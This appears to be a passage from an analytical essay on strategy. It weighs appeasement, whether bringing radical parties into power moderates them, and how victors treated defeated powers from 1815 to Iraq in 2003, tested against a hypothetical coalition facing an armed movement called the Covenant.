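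The statistics do not show how much of the danger comes from a loss of reputation. A country that gives up land may face new challenges because it has become easier to beat, or because its neighbour had a longer list of claims all along. Both could contribute to the fifteenfold figure. The 60 per cent figure is better evidence that backing down itself damages a country's reputation, because it excludes the rival that made the gain. But countries that yield may also be weaker in ways that their neighbours can see and the data do not record. Reputation probably matters, but less than the headline results suggest, and mostly in disputes similar to the one in which a country backed down.

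### Concessions that freed a country to face someone else

Britain gave way to the United States three times around 1900. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist any British attempt to occupy land disputed between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain agreed to arbitration. It then accepted America's right to build a canal across Central America, and it largely conceded a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. These concessions did not bring the further demands that the *Saturday Review*, a London weekly, had predicted would follow perpetual surrender. The two countries never fought over these questions, and they were allies by 1917.

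Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, explains why a country might reasonably appease a challenger. Fighting the first challenger may convince the others that a government is tough, as in the chain-store game, but it also uses up the forces needed to deter them. Suppose the coalition has 10,000 soldiers and needs 8,000 to keep the hill clans quiet, but would lose 3,000 in a war with the fishing ports. If it fights the ports, the clans will attack even though they believe it is tough, because it will have only 7,000 soldiers left. A tough coalition would therefore concede to the ports as readily as a timid one, so the clans learn nothing about its resolve from the concession.

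In Treisman's model, conceding to the first challenger is the only equilibrium when fighting is expensive enough. The more aggressive the second challenger, the more likely it is that a government should concede to the first, because the government will need its forces later. Britain was in a similar position. It regarded France and Russia, whose combined battle fleets nearly matched its own, as more serious rivals than the United States, and during the Boer War of 1899–1902 it had 300,000 troops tied down in South Africa. Its retreat over Venezuela did not embolden France. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

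Fashoda is a limited test, because Britain's concessions on the canal and Alaska came later and its naval power alone might explain the French retreat. The American reaction is better evidence. In 1896 a Philadelphia newspaper wrote that no American had dreamed of attributing Britain's moderation to cowardice.

Treisman contrasts this with Spain under Philip IV, whose ministers treated every crisis as a test of reputation. In the late 1620s Spain fought over the succession to the Italian duchy of Mantua and cut its spending on the army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. Fighting over Mantua did not intimidate the Dutch, who captured Spain's treasure fleet in 1628 and soon took towns in Europe and part of Brazil. Spain's efforts to raise more money at home helped provoke revolts in Catalonia and Portugal in 1640. Spain also suffered plague and economic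 depression. Treisman presents the two empires as illustrations of his argument, not as a test of it.

Britain faced the same shortage of forces in the 1930s. In December 1937 its military chiefs warned that they could not foresee being able to protect the empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and they urged the government to reduce the number of its enemies. Treisman's argument would support concessions to Italy or Japan to face Germany. Chamberlain had proposed something close to that in 1934, when he suggested giving up the defence of the Singapore naval base to pay for an air force that could deter Hitler, but the cabinet refused. In 1938 Britain instead made its largest concession to Germany, the most dangerous of the three.

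The United States' aims were limited to the Americas. The canal would help the American navy move between two oceans, but Britain had little reason to expect an American attack and saved its forces for rivals it feared more. Germany wanted far more than Britain would give, and gaining the Sudetenland helped it take the next territory. Before conceding anything to the Covenant, the coalition can ask whether the concession would help the Covenant in a war, whether the coalition could still refuse the next demand, and whether it needs its soldiers elsewhere. The coalition can't easily tell what the Covenant would settle for, so until it knows more, it should offer farmland and keep the mountain pass.

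## Whether inclusion moderates radical parties

Many political scientists think that giving a party a share can change what it wants. According to the inclusion-moderation hypothesis, radical groups become more moderate when they take part in elections, parliaments and governments alongside their rivals. A coalition that hesitates to hand over the mountain pass assumes that the Covenant's aims will stay the same whatever it receives. If the hypothesis is right, three provinces and some seats in an assembly could do more than prevent a revolt, because the Covenant's next leaders might no longer want to rule over unbelievers.

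Schwedler (2011), in *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, distinguishes two changes that people often confuse. Behavioural moderation is a change in conduct, such as giving up violence, running candidates and compromising. Ideological moderation is a change in beliefs, from a closed and rigid worldview to one more tolerant of alternatives. A party can easily change its conduct without changing its beliefs. If the Covenant has done only that, it will keep the peace only as long as it benefits from doing so, and the coalition still needs its garrisons. The coalition can send most of the soldiers home if the Covenant has also changed its aims.

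### Why a share might change a party

One reason radical parties moderate is to win more votes. If 15 per cent of the country shares the Covenant's creed and the party wants 30 per cent of the vote, half its voters will have to be people who don't share it. European socialists and Catholics entered elections expecting quick gains, and gradually compromised on their original aims. A party content with its 15 per cent doesn't have this reason to compromise.

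A party without a majority also needs allies, who can refuse to work with it. Janine Clark studied a Jordanian committee of opposition parties that included Islamists, leftists and liberals. She found that the Islamists would bargain about many things but not about matters that Islamic law fully settles. The Covenant might likewise trade away its tax policy but keep its views on unbelievers.

A party with salaries, offices and a legal headquarters also has more to lose, because the state can take them away. Güneş Murat Tezcür, who compared Islamists in Turkey and Iran, points out that becoming an electoral party exposes a movement to surveillance and makes it more vulnerable to a crackdown.

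Finally, leaders may learn from contact with their rivals and come to believe in positions they first adopted as tactics. Schwedler doubts that this explains much. If two politicians have the same experiences and only one becomes more moderate, "learning" describes the change but doesn't explain it. A party can also learn to be more radical by dealing with a regime that never intends to share power.

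Inclusion can also strengthen radical parties instead of moderating them, since office brings money, legitimacy and sometimes control of the police, courts or schools. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Dilemma of "Normalization"* notes that Hezbollah, the armed Shia movement in Lebanon, has become a regular member of coalition governments. It kept its own army while it held cabinet seats. When the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network in 2008, the group's fighters seized much of west Beirut. The settlement that followed gave the Hezbollah-led opposition enough ministers to block major decisions.

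Both effects can occur in the bargaining model. A revolt is worth 0.20 to the strong Covenant, so a share worth 0.25, which it would forfeit by revolting, is enough to deter it. If the share includes the interior ministry and raises the Covenant's chance of winning a revolt from 30 to 50 per cent, revolting is worth 0.40. The same share then no longer deters it, so observers would see a moderate party turn radical even though its aims had not changed.

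### Islamist parties with a share of power

Schwedler's *Faith in moderation* compares two parties that had similar opportunities in the 1990s. The Islamic Action Front grew out of Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood. Islah, in Yemen, brought Islamists together with tribal leaders and governed for a time with the president's party. By the middle of the decade, the Front routinely worked with leftists and liberals. Islah as a whole did not adapt in this way, even though it had good reason to look for new allies once its pact with the president began to break down in 1994.

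Schwedler attributes the difference to how the parties made decisions. The Front held long internal debates about whether Islam permits participation in pluralist politics, then voted, and the losing side accepted the result. Islah was more divided and never held such debates. On this account, inclusion gives a party an opportunity to reconsider its aims, which it may not take. With only two cases, though, the Front may have held the debates because many of its members had already changed their minds.

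Islah later joined Yemen's socialists in an opposition alliance, so it cooperated more after losing its place in government than while it had one. Michaelle Browers, who studied the alliance, cautions that such partnerships last partly because the members avoid subjects like religion and the position of women. In Jordan, the Front boycotted two elections, returned, and won 31 of 138 seats in 2024. The following year, the government banned the Brotherhood, but not the Front, after accusing some Brotherhood members of a sabotage plot.

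Ağralı (2025), in *Jordanian and Moroccan Opposition in the Post Arab Spring Era*, contrasts the Front with Morocco's Justice and Development Party, which led the government from 2011 under a king who kept the most important powers. The party accepted policies it had long opposed, including diplomatic relations with Israel. In 2021 it fell from 125 seats to 13 and left office peacefully. Other Islamists might conclude from this that moderation does not benefit them.

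Carrie Rosefsky Wickham studied Egypt's Wasat Party, which Muslim Brotherhood activists founded in 1996 after breaking with the movement over its goals and methods. Its leaders had shunned leftists in the 1970s and 1980s but campaigned with them for political reform in the 1990s. Wickham argues that positions they took for tactical reasons became matters of principle. Schwedler finds her evidence convincing for two individuals, but notes that the party falls well short of Wickham's definition of moderation, which requires a real commitment to democratic principles. The regime denied the party a licence until 2011, so its founders changed their views without much share in political power.

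Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood had run candidates for decades, and many scholars thought this had made it more pragmatic. After the 2011 uprising, its party won the largest bloc in parliament and its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency. In November 2012 Morsi decreed that no court could overturn his decisions, and his allies rushed a new constitution to a referendum. The army removed him in July 2013. In August, security forces killed more than 800 people in one day while clearing a protest camp, and by the end of the year the government had declared the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation. Some younger members took up arms, while older leaders continued to reject violence.

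Morsi's critics see his presidency as proof that the Brotherhood's moderation was tactical. His defenders reply that before he took office, judges had dissolved the elected parliament and the generals had claimed its powers. A party that expects to lose its share of power soon has reason to take as much as it can while it is in office. Morsi's one year in power is too short to tell which explanation is right.

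In January 1992, Algeria's army cancelled an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win, before anyone could see whether inclusion would moderate the party. The civil war that followed probably killed more than 100,000 people. The Front's armed wing eventually gave up fighting. According to Omar Ashour, who studied why militants abandon violence, the groups that did so had faced repression, but they had also received inducements, interacted with outsiders, and had leaders with enough standing to justify the change. The Armed Islamic Group, Algeria's most brutal faction, lacked such leaders and did not abandon violence. Repression may therefore help to moderate a group if the state also offers it something.

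### Two readings of Turkey

Exclusion appears to have moderated Islamist politics in Turkey. In 1997 the generals forced out the Islamist prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan, and the Constitutional Court closed his party the next year and its successor in 2001. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and other younger members then founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP). It dropped Erbakan's hostility to the European Union, won the 2002 election, and passed reforms intended to qualify Turkey for EU membership.

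But the state never excluded these politicians completely. It closed their parties but let most of them start new ones, and Erdoğan had already been mayor of Istanbul. They knew that a confrontational party would lose its share and that a softer one could probably keep it. Politicians with no way back into politics would have had much less reason to change. Berna Turam adds that many secular Turks also moderated and became more accepting of religious politicians, so part of the change was on the secular side.

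The AKP's later record suggests that much of its earlier moderation depended on institutions that could punish it. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the party. Over the following years the generals lost their political power and the government gained more control over the courts. After a failed coup in 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2025 the authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, Erdoğan's most popular rival. The AKP may always have wanted this much power, or it may have come to want it during its long years in office.

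### The radical right in Western Europe

Western European countries have treated anti-immigration parties very differently. In Belgium, the other parties agreed to refuse all cooperation with the Flemish radical right, a policy known as a *cordon sanitaire*. In Austria, conservatives governed with the radical right.

Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug compared ten radical parties in 2007. Those that other parties had shunned remained extreme, while the rest became more moderate. In a check that used experts' ratings, the gap between the two groups was about one point on a roughly ten-point left–right scale. That check had only 15 observations, and the main results relied on where voters placed the parties. Voters may consider a party more moderate simply because respectable politicians work with it. *Mainstream sellouts* notes that inclusion leads people to see the radical right as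 a legitimate part of the system.

Akkerman and Rooduijn, in *Pariahs or partners?*, looked instead at the parties' policies on immigration and integration. Shunned parties had changed little, but the researchers found no evidence that the cordon had kept them from changing. They also did not find that inclusion had moderated the others. Their result is more relevant to the coalition, which needs to know what the Covenant would do to unbelievers, not how respectable it seems.

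Joining a government can also split a party. The Finns Party entered Finland's government in 2015. Governing moderated its ministers, but in 2017 the party's members elected a hardliner, Jussi Halla-aho, as leader. The ministers left and founded a new party, which won no seats at the next election, while the Finns Party took 17.5 per cent of the vote. Austria's Freedom Party fell from 27 to 10 per cent of the vote after joining a government in 2000, and then split. The Freedom Party came first in the 2024 election with 29 per cent, on a platform that included the "remigration" of foreigners.

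Established parties often try to shrink a radical rival by copying its policies. In *How established parties reduce other parties' electoral support*, Van Spanje and De Graaf found that this works mainly when the largest established competitor also rules out all cooperation with the party. Voters who want less immigration can then get it from a party able to govern, and a vote for the excluded party seems wasted. Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi studied twelve Western European countries and found no evidence that copying reduced support for the radical right, and some sign that copying increased it.

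Copying an excluded party's policies also gives its voters some of what they want without giving its leaders a share of power. If the coalition funded the Covenant's schools and protected its holy days, ordinary members might lose interest in the revolt even though the bishops had no seats. In Europe, though, copying radical parties' policies can harm immigrants.

### Parties that were already changing

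All of these comparisons have the same weakness, which is that governments may mostly admit parties that are already moderating. Suppose that half of 100 radical parties are moderating for other reasons and that inclusion has no effect. If governments admit 40 of the moderating parties and 10 of the others, inclusion will look very effective, because 80 per cent of the included parties will moderate, compared with 20 per cent of the excluded ones.

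Established parties seem to choose roughly this way. In a study of 31 anti-immigration parties, van Spanje's *Parties beyond the pale* found that size and ideology largely explained which ones other parties shunned. Established parties tended to avoid a party whose votes they did not need, especially if they could portray its views as unacceptable. This undermines the 2007 comparison, which relied on the assumption that each country's political traditions determined how others treated a party, regardless of the party's own attitudes.

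Research on Islamists has a similar problem. Tezcür argues that elections moderate people who have already given up radical views, and Browers thinks the moderates had to exist before any cooperation could begin. Schwedler adds that few studies cover groups that had tried to overthrow a government by force, and that foreign researchers mostly meet the more liberal leaders in big cities. There is therefore least evidence about parties like the Covenant, which has thousands of armed followers and no experience of elections. Former rebels such as RENAMO resemble it more closely than most of these parties do.

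### The dispute over the AfD

German politicians call their refusal to work with Alternative for Germany (AfD) the "firewall". The AfD began in 2013 as a party opposed to the euro and moved steadily to the right. Some of that shift came before the Christian Democrats (CDU) formally ruled out cooperation in 2018, so the firewall cannot have caused all of it.

In September 2026 the AfD won about 44 per cent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, where the authorities classify it as far-right extremist. The CDU fell from 37 to 18 per cent, according to the exit poll in Xinhua's *Far-right AfD scores record win in German state election* (2026). The AfD had 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. Its candidate for state premier, Ulrich Siegmund, had said before the election that he would govern only with an absolute majority, but afterwards he said he was open to a coalition.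 One would expect this change of tactics from a party that suddenly needs allies, and it does not show any change in aims.

The other parties together hold 44 seats, so they can form a majority only if nearly all of them, from the conservatives to the Left, vote the same way. They also have to trust each other in secret ballots. In October an AfD candidate became president of the state parliament, and the Social Democrats demanded that the CDU explain where four of his votes had come from (Helfenberger, *Woher kamen die vier Stimmen für den AfD-Kandidaten?*, 2026). The CDU then decided that all its members would leave the chamber during the vote for premier (Kleinschmidt, *CDU wird bei Siegmund-Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt den Saal verlassen*, 2026).

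The vote was due on 8 December. The Irish Times' *Can the centre hold?* (2026) reported that Siegmund said he had made deals with deputies from several parties. According to Kern's *Showdown in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), by that morning the Social Democrats and Greens were backing a CDU candidate after all, while the BSW, a small populist party, planned to abstain.

Stuttgarter Zeitung's *CDU-Abgeordnete offen für AfD-Anträge und gegen Kritik aus Baden-Württemberg* (2026) reported that two CDU deputies in the state want more freedom to work with the AfD on single issues. But critics of the firewall against cooperation with the AfD rarely explain what should replace it. Schmoll (2026), in *Das schwarze Loch der Brandmauer-Kritiker*, points out that nobody with much influence is calling for coalitions with the AfD.

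The firewall has failed to keep the AfD small, but Austria's radical right also grew, and Austria had no firewall. The firewall has so far kept the AfD out of government, though the other parties have to give up more to exclude it with every seat it wins. If they considered letting it in, they would have to ask which offices it could use to stay in government.

### Hitler's cabinet of January 1933

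German conservatives made a catastrophic mistake in January 1933 when they brought the Nazis into government. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Franz von Papen, the conservative vice-chancellor who had arranged the deal, expected to control Hitler and reportedly told a doubter, "We've hired him."

Within a month, after a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. In March parliament gave the cabinet power to make laws by itself, and by mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

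Hardly any of the pressures towards moderation applied to Hitler. He needed votes in only one more election, which his minister Hermann Göring told industrialists would probably be the last for a hundred years. He needed allies only until parliament gave up its powers. He could still lose his office, but only Hindenburg or the army could have removed him, and neither wanted to. He had little time to learn from his partners, and the Nazi party held no debates and votes like the Islamic Action Front's, because its members had to obey him.

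The Nazis' share of power also gave them the means to take the rest. Göring took charge of the police in Prussia, which held about three-fifths of Germany's people, and enrolled some 50,000 men as auxiliaries, most of them from the Nazis' own paramilitary forces. Giving them a finance ministry instead would have been far less dangerous, but Hitler had already turned down a lesser post, the vice-chancellorship, in August 1932.

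Hitler's appointment as chancellor is weaker evidence against including radicals in a democracy than people often suppose, because many of the conservatives who backed it wanted to end parliamentary government themselves and hoped to use his mass following to do it. They were not offering him a share of power in return for accepting democratic rules. Excluding the Nazis also had a drawback, because they and the Communists together held more than half the seats, and any government without either party had to rely on the president's emergency powers. But the Nazis had lost two million votes between July and November 1932, and keeping them out longer might have weakened them further.

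The conservatives could also have learned from a recent case. In January 1930 the Nazi Wilhelm Frick became minister of the interior and education in the state of Thuringia, in coalition with conservative parties. He put Nazis into the police and introduced nationalist prayers in schools, so holding office had not moderated him. But Thuringia's parliament still had the power to dismiss him, and used it in April 1931.

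## How victors treated defeated powers

A victor has far more choice over terms than the bargainers described so far. If the coalition defeats the Covenant and occupies its valleys, the Covenant will sign nearly any terms. Once the Covenant has recovered, the coalition must either keep enforcing those terms or have offered something that the Covenant still prefers to war a generation later.

The victors of 1815, 1919 and 1945 dealt with this problem in different ways.

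| | France, 1815 | Germany, 1919 | Germany, 1945 | Japan, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Kept roughly its borders of 1790 | Lost 13% of its land | Lost about a quarter of its 1937 land; the Allies divided the rest | Lost its empire |
| Payments | 700 million francs | 132 billion gold marks on paper, of which it paid about 20 billion | Factories, goods and prisoners' labour | Assets abroad, then modest payments to Asian countries |
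| Occupation | Part of the country, for three years | The Rhineland, until 1930 | The whole country; in the west until 1955 | The whole country, until 1952 |
| Place in the new order | Joined the great powers' meetings in 1818 | Outside the League of Nations until 1926 | West Germany joined NATO in 1955; East Germany joined the Soviet bloc | American ally from 1952 |
| Old leadership | Napoleon went into exile; many of his officials stayed | The Kaiser fled; most generals, judges and officials stayed | The Allies banned the Nazi party and tried its leaders | The emperor stayed; the Allies tried generals and ministers |

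The settlement of 1945 does not fit the common view that the victors' generosity in 1815 led to a long peace and their vindictiveness in 1919 led to Hitler. In 1944 George Orwell doubted that the Russians would want a "super-Versailles" with partition, enormous reparations and forced labour. According to an H-Diplo essay, the Allies did want such terms, and the harsh peace they made has lasted.

### France after Napoleon

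The generous peace with France failed within a year. In the treaty of May 1814, the victors let France keep slightly more territory than it had held in 1792 and demanded no indemnity. They gave Napoleon Elba to rule, with a pension of 2 million francs a year from the French government. King Louis XVIII never paid it, and Napoleon heard rumours that the powers meant to move him somewhere more remote. In March 1815 he landed in France with about a thousand men and reached Paris in less than three weeks. He might have returned anyway, since he knew how unpopular the king was, but the unpaid pension gave him little reason to trust the rest of the bargain.

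After Waterloo the victors took more land from France, demanded 700 million francs and stationed 150,000 soldiers there at French expense. The troops were to stay for up to five years, but France arranged to pay early, and in 1818 the victors agreed to withdraw and invited France to their regular meetings. As a precaution, they also secretly renewed their alliance against it. France did not fight any of the four main victors until 1854, when it joined Britain against Russia.

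The victors excluded Napoleon for good by exiling him to St Helena, but they did not exclude the many people who had gained from the Revolution. Louis XVIII's constitution let people who had bought land confiscated from the church and the nobility keep it. Exhaustion after two decades of war and the alliance between the four main victors may explain the long peace that followed just as well as these concessions do.

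### Whether the Versailles terms caused the next war

The economist John Maynard Keynes resigned from the British delegation in Paris over the 1919 peace terms and attacked them in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. He argued that Germany, having lost coal, iron, ships and colonies, could not pay nearly as much as the Allies wanted, and that trying to make it pay would ruin all of central Europe, which depended on German industry. If the Allies deliberately impoverished the region, he wrote, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp". He proposed that Germany owe a total of £2 billion, without interest, and that property it had already surrendered count towards this sum.

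The historian Sally Marks argued for much of her career that Germany could have paid its reparations. *The Demonization of Versailles* (Keylor, 2013) largely endorses her case. Much of the land Germany lost had French, Walloon, Danish or Polish inhabitants. The war had devastated parts of France and Belgium but left German industry intact. By a French estimate, France, with a much smaller economy, paid nearly as much in the two years after its defeat in 1871 as Germany paid between 1919 and 1932. German taxes were unusually low, and Marks argued that raising them to western European levels would have been enough to cover reparations, according to Times Higher Education's *A costly settling of accounts*. The historian Stephen Schuker calculated that Germany paid nothing on balance, because it used American loans to pay reparations and then defaulted on the loans.

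In 1921 the Allies set German reparations at 132 billion gold marks, a total that was partly for show. Allied leaders had promised their voters that Germany would pay for everything, though they knew it could not. They put 82 billion marks into bonds that hardly anyone expected Germany to redeem. The other 50 billion was not far above Keynes's figure of about 40 billion, although Germany had to pay interest on the 50 billion.

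Marks also disputes the claim that the Treaty of Versailles insulted Germany morally. She points out in *The Myths of Reparations* that the article Germans called the war guilt clause does not mention guilt. It made Germany and its allies responsible for the damage, and the victors put almost identical wording into their treaties with those allies. Germany had imposed tougher terms on Russia in the 1918 Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. According to History News Network, it took lands that held 55 million people, over half of Russia's industry and nearly all its coal mines.

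Marks has the better of the economic argument, but it is less clear that a German government could have survived doing what she recommends. Nationalists assassinated Matthias Erzberger, who had signed the armistice and later raised taxes as finance minister, in 1921. The following year, nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, who wanted to show good faith by paying.

RealClearHistory (2017) describes the Germans' grievance. They had expected to negotiate as a significant and perhaps equal partner, but the Allies gave them almost no say and kept the new democracy out of the community of democratic nations. The generals who had run the war avoided signing anything, so the democrats who replaced them took the blame. A coalition that overthrows the Covenant's bishops and then humiliates the moderates who succeed them would make the same mistake.

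Marks thinks the Allies humiliated Germany too little. The German army marched home in formation, the fighting had taken place abroad, and many Germans came to believe that traitors at home had robbed them of victory. When foreign armies entered Paris in 1814 and 1871, nobody could deny that France had been defeated. She suggests that an Allied march through Berlin might have been worth the brief humiliation. However, the French accepted that they had lost the war in 1871 but never accepted the loss of Alsace and Lorraine, so a parade in Berlin might not have reconciled Germans to their new border with Poland.

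Her other criticism, about enforcement, is more convincing. US President Woodrow Wilson and British Prime Minister David Lloyd George did not want to police the treaty. The United States withdrew from European affairs, Britain concentrated on its empire, and France was widely condemned when it occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations. Yet the treaty had left Germany potentially the strongest state in Europe. Gentler terms would have left it stronger still, so they could have prevented another war only by changing what Germans wanted or whom they chose to lead them.

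### Austerity and the Nazi vote

The Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, nine years after the Treaty of Versailles, then 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. Meanwhile, the victors were giving up much of what they had imposed. They withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland in June 1930, suspended reparations in 1931 and in effect cancelled them in July 1932. Anger at the treaty helped the Nazis, but it can't explain why their support rose so late and so fast.

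Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) tested another explanation in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree while the economy was collapsing. Between 1930 and 1932, central government spending fell by 14 per cent in real terms, and state spending fell by 8 per cent. The researchers followed 98 cities and 1,024 districts through the four national elections from 1930 to 1933, and adjusted for unemployment and economic output.

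In the main estimate for cities, a fall in spending of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) went with a rise in the Nazi vote share of 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent range of 0.15 to 0.68. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest link to the Nazi vote. In a smaller group of cities, those where death rates rose also shifted towards the Nazis, which suggests that hardship was part of the reason.

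A bad local slump could have caused both the spending cuts and the Nazi votes. To account for this, the researchers predicted each city's cuts from how much it had relied on central government money in 1929, before austerity began. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but budgets differed. They again found a link between austerity and Nazi gains with both methods. The results for wage taxes are weaker, and they disappear if the comparison excludes the election of March 1933, when the Nazis were already in office and intimidating their opponents.

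Comparing these places shows that a policy chosen in Berlin mattered a great deal to the vote. It cannot measure the treaty's own effect, because all of them were under the same treaty. Reparations also played an indirect part, because Brüning hoped that visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and help end them. They ended a few weeks after he left office.

### Force and recovery after 1945

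The Allies refused to bargain with the Nazis. They demanded unconditional surrender, occupied all of Germany, banned the party and hanged ten of its leaders at Nuremberg. About 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe and the lands Germany lost. At first, American orders forbade steps to revive the German economy beyond what the occupation needed.

This treatment provoked hardly any armed resistance. The Nazis had planned a guerrilla movement, the Werewolves, but it achieved little after the surrender. In the bargaining model's terms, a German who considered fighting on in 1946 had no chance of winning and much to lose.

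The Americans later offered West Germany a share in the postwar order, mainly because they wanted it on their side against the Soviet Union. They replaced their restrictive occupation orders in 1947 and began sending Marshall Plan aid the next year. In 1951 West Germany joined France and four other countries in a common market for coal and steel. Its creditors cut its old debts roughly in half in 1953, and two years later it joined NATO with an army of its own. Most Germans could now expect to gain far more from the new order than from overturning it, even though many had not yet changed their minds about Nazism. In American surveys in 1946 and 1947, roughly half of those asked thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out.

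The Soviet Union removed much of East Germany's industry, gave it far less help than West Germany received, and put down an uprising with tanks in 1953. East Germany did not start a war either, so recovery and alliance were not necessary to prevent another German attack, as long as the victor was willing to keep an army in the country. But the Western victors gained a willing ally in West Germany. About three million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built a wall to stop them, and Soviet troops were still there when the state collapsed.

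In Japan the Americans kept the emperor, whom many Japanese regarded as sacred. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, warned in January 1946 that putting him on trial might require a million extra troops for years. MacArthur wanted to keep the emperor and may have exaggerated, but his warning clearly illustrates the strategic argument for inclusion. The emperor lost his political power, renounced his claim to divinity, and helped make the occupation acceptable. Chinese and Koreans who wanted him tried had little say in the decision.

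### How far denazification went

The Allies also had to decide what to do with more than eight million members of the Nazi party. In the American zone, about 13 million adults filled in forms about their past. About 3.5 million of them were liable to face proceedings, but amnesties cleared most before a hearing. German tribunals put fewer than 2,000 people in the most serious category and classed many others as mere "followers".

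West Germany then reversed much of the purge. A 1951 law allowed most dismissed officials to return to public service. Of 170 senior lawyers who worked in the federal justice ministry between 1949 and 1973, 90 had belonged to the Nazi party. Hans Globke, who had co-written a legal commentary on the Nazi race laws, ran the chancellor's office for ten years.

The ban on Nazism as a political programme was much firmer. Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party, which won 11 per cent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony in 1951. The Constitutional Court dissolved it the next year. Former Nazis could have careers and pensions, and they could vote, but not for a Nazi party. This arrangement probably made the new state more stable, because millions of people with something to hide now had careers and pensions to lose. It also meant that many murderers went free, and that survivors seeking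 justice might face a judge who had served Hitler.

### Do imposed settlements last longer?

The settlements of 1815 and 1945 lasted much longer than that of 1919, although the victors largely dictated all three. In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) studied how long peace lasted after 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, most of them far smaller than a world war. They found that peace lasted longest when one side had imposed the settlement. Once they controlled for the type of settlement, whether the dispute had ended in victory, compromise or stalemate made no significant difference to how long peace lasted.

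*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) studied ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. The effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. The strength of the written ceasefire agreement made almost no difference.

These results do not prove that dictating terms brings peace, because a state can usually impose a settlement only if it is much stronger than its opponent, and the same strength discourages the loser from fighting again. Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, note that researchers have rarely examined why some imposed settlements last longer than others, which is what a victor most needs to know when choosing its terms.

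For civil wars, Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, counted how often fighting resumed in wars that ended between 1940 and 2002.

| How the war ended | Wars | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

The difference between settlements and victories remained significant when Toft adjusted for ethnic or religious divisions, territory and the number of deaths. But if two of the five failed settlements had held, the failure rate for settlements would have been 13 per cent, close to the 12 per cent for all victories. The settled wars had lasted 173 months on average, compared with 66 for those that ended in victory, so they may have been harder to end by any means, although Toft found no sign that duration explained the result. Caplan also found that settlements break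 down more often than victories, though UN peacekeepers seemed to help when they supported a settlement.

Peter Wallensteen reached a different conclusion by judging peace on more than the absence of war. According to the Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace*, he also considered whether people were physically secure and treated with dignity. By that standard, settlements since the Cold War have done better than victories.

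Replacing a government can also move the violence inside the country. E-International Relations cites Iraq and Afghanistan as further evidence that regime change removes a military threat to other states. Yet more than 40 per cent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*. Some of these countries were probably heading for civil war anyway.

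West Germany and Japan may be poor guides to what a victor can achieve elsewhere. *Forced to Be Free* describes a dispute between optimists, who cite these two cases, and pessimists, who see them as exceptions. According to a Belfer Center summary, removing only the leader is the approach least likely to bring democracy. Building new institutions works better, but only where economic and social conditions already favour democracy, as they did in West Germany and Japan, which were industrial countries with experience of elections.

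### The purge of the Baath party

In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party and banned them from public employment. According to the Middle East Institute, the order also covered full party members of any rank who worked in the top three levels of management in government institutions. Iraqi politicians took over the process that September. Many Sunnis saw the purge as directed at them because Sunni Arabs had dominated Saddam's inner circle.

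The International Center for Transitional Justice concluded in *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013) that the purge polarised politics and led many state functions to collapse. Its main recommendation was to vet officials rather than purge them, which would have meant examining their conduct as well as their rank.

It is harder to show that the purge caused the insurgency. About 10,000 people left office in the first three months. The research organisation RAND noted that this was fewer than the senior jobs that normally change hands with a new American president, and the Iraq Inquiry repeats the comparison. But an American official who leaves can find other work and return under a later president, while the Iraqi order was a ban on public employment. A week after the order, the occupation also dissolved the army, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of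 work. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two decisions, and the insurgents were also fighting the occupation itself.

Fanlo (2016), in *A Ba'athist Insurgency*, compared the leaders of the insurgency with the elite of Saddam's regime. The insurgent leaders were less likely to be of tribal origin or from central Iraq, and more likely to come from the west of the country or abroad. These differences count against the simplest explanation, that the purge drove the old elite into revolt. But dismissed officials could have supplied money, expertise and recruits without leading the insurgency, and Fanlo also recommends a fairer division of power between Sunnis and Shias.

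Middle East Forum's *Misguided reconciliation with Baathists* argues that relaxing Iraq's purge of Baathists caused violence. It says car bombings rose by 300 per cent within a month after the occupation reinstated former Baathists in the spring of 2004. The siege of Fallujah and a separate Shia uprising happened at the same time, so the timing is weak evidence that the reinstatements caused the bombings.

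The purge of Nazis in Germany had also been broad and clumsy at first. But the Americans had about 1.6 million soldiers there when the war ended, compared with roughly 150,000 in Iraq in 2003. Germans also had good reason to expect that former party members could soon work again. In Iraq, the occupiers excluded people they lacked the forces to contain, and gave them little sign that the exclusion would end.

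### Peace between North and South

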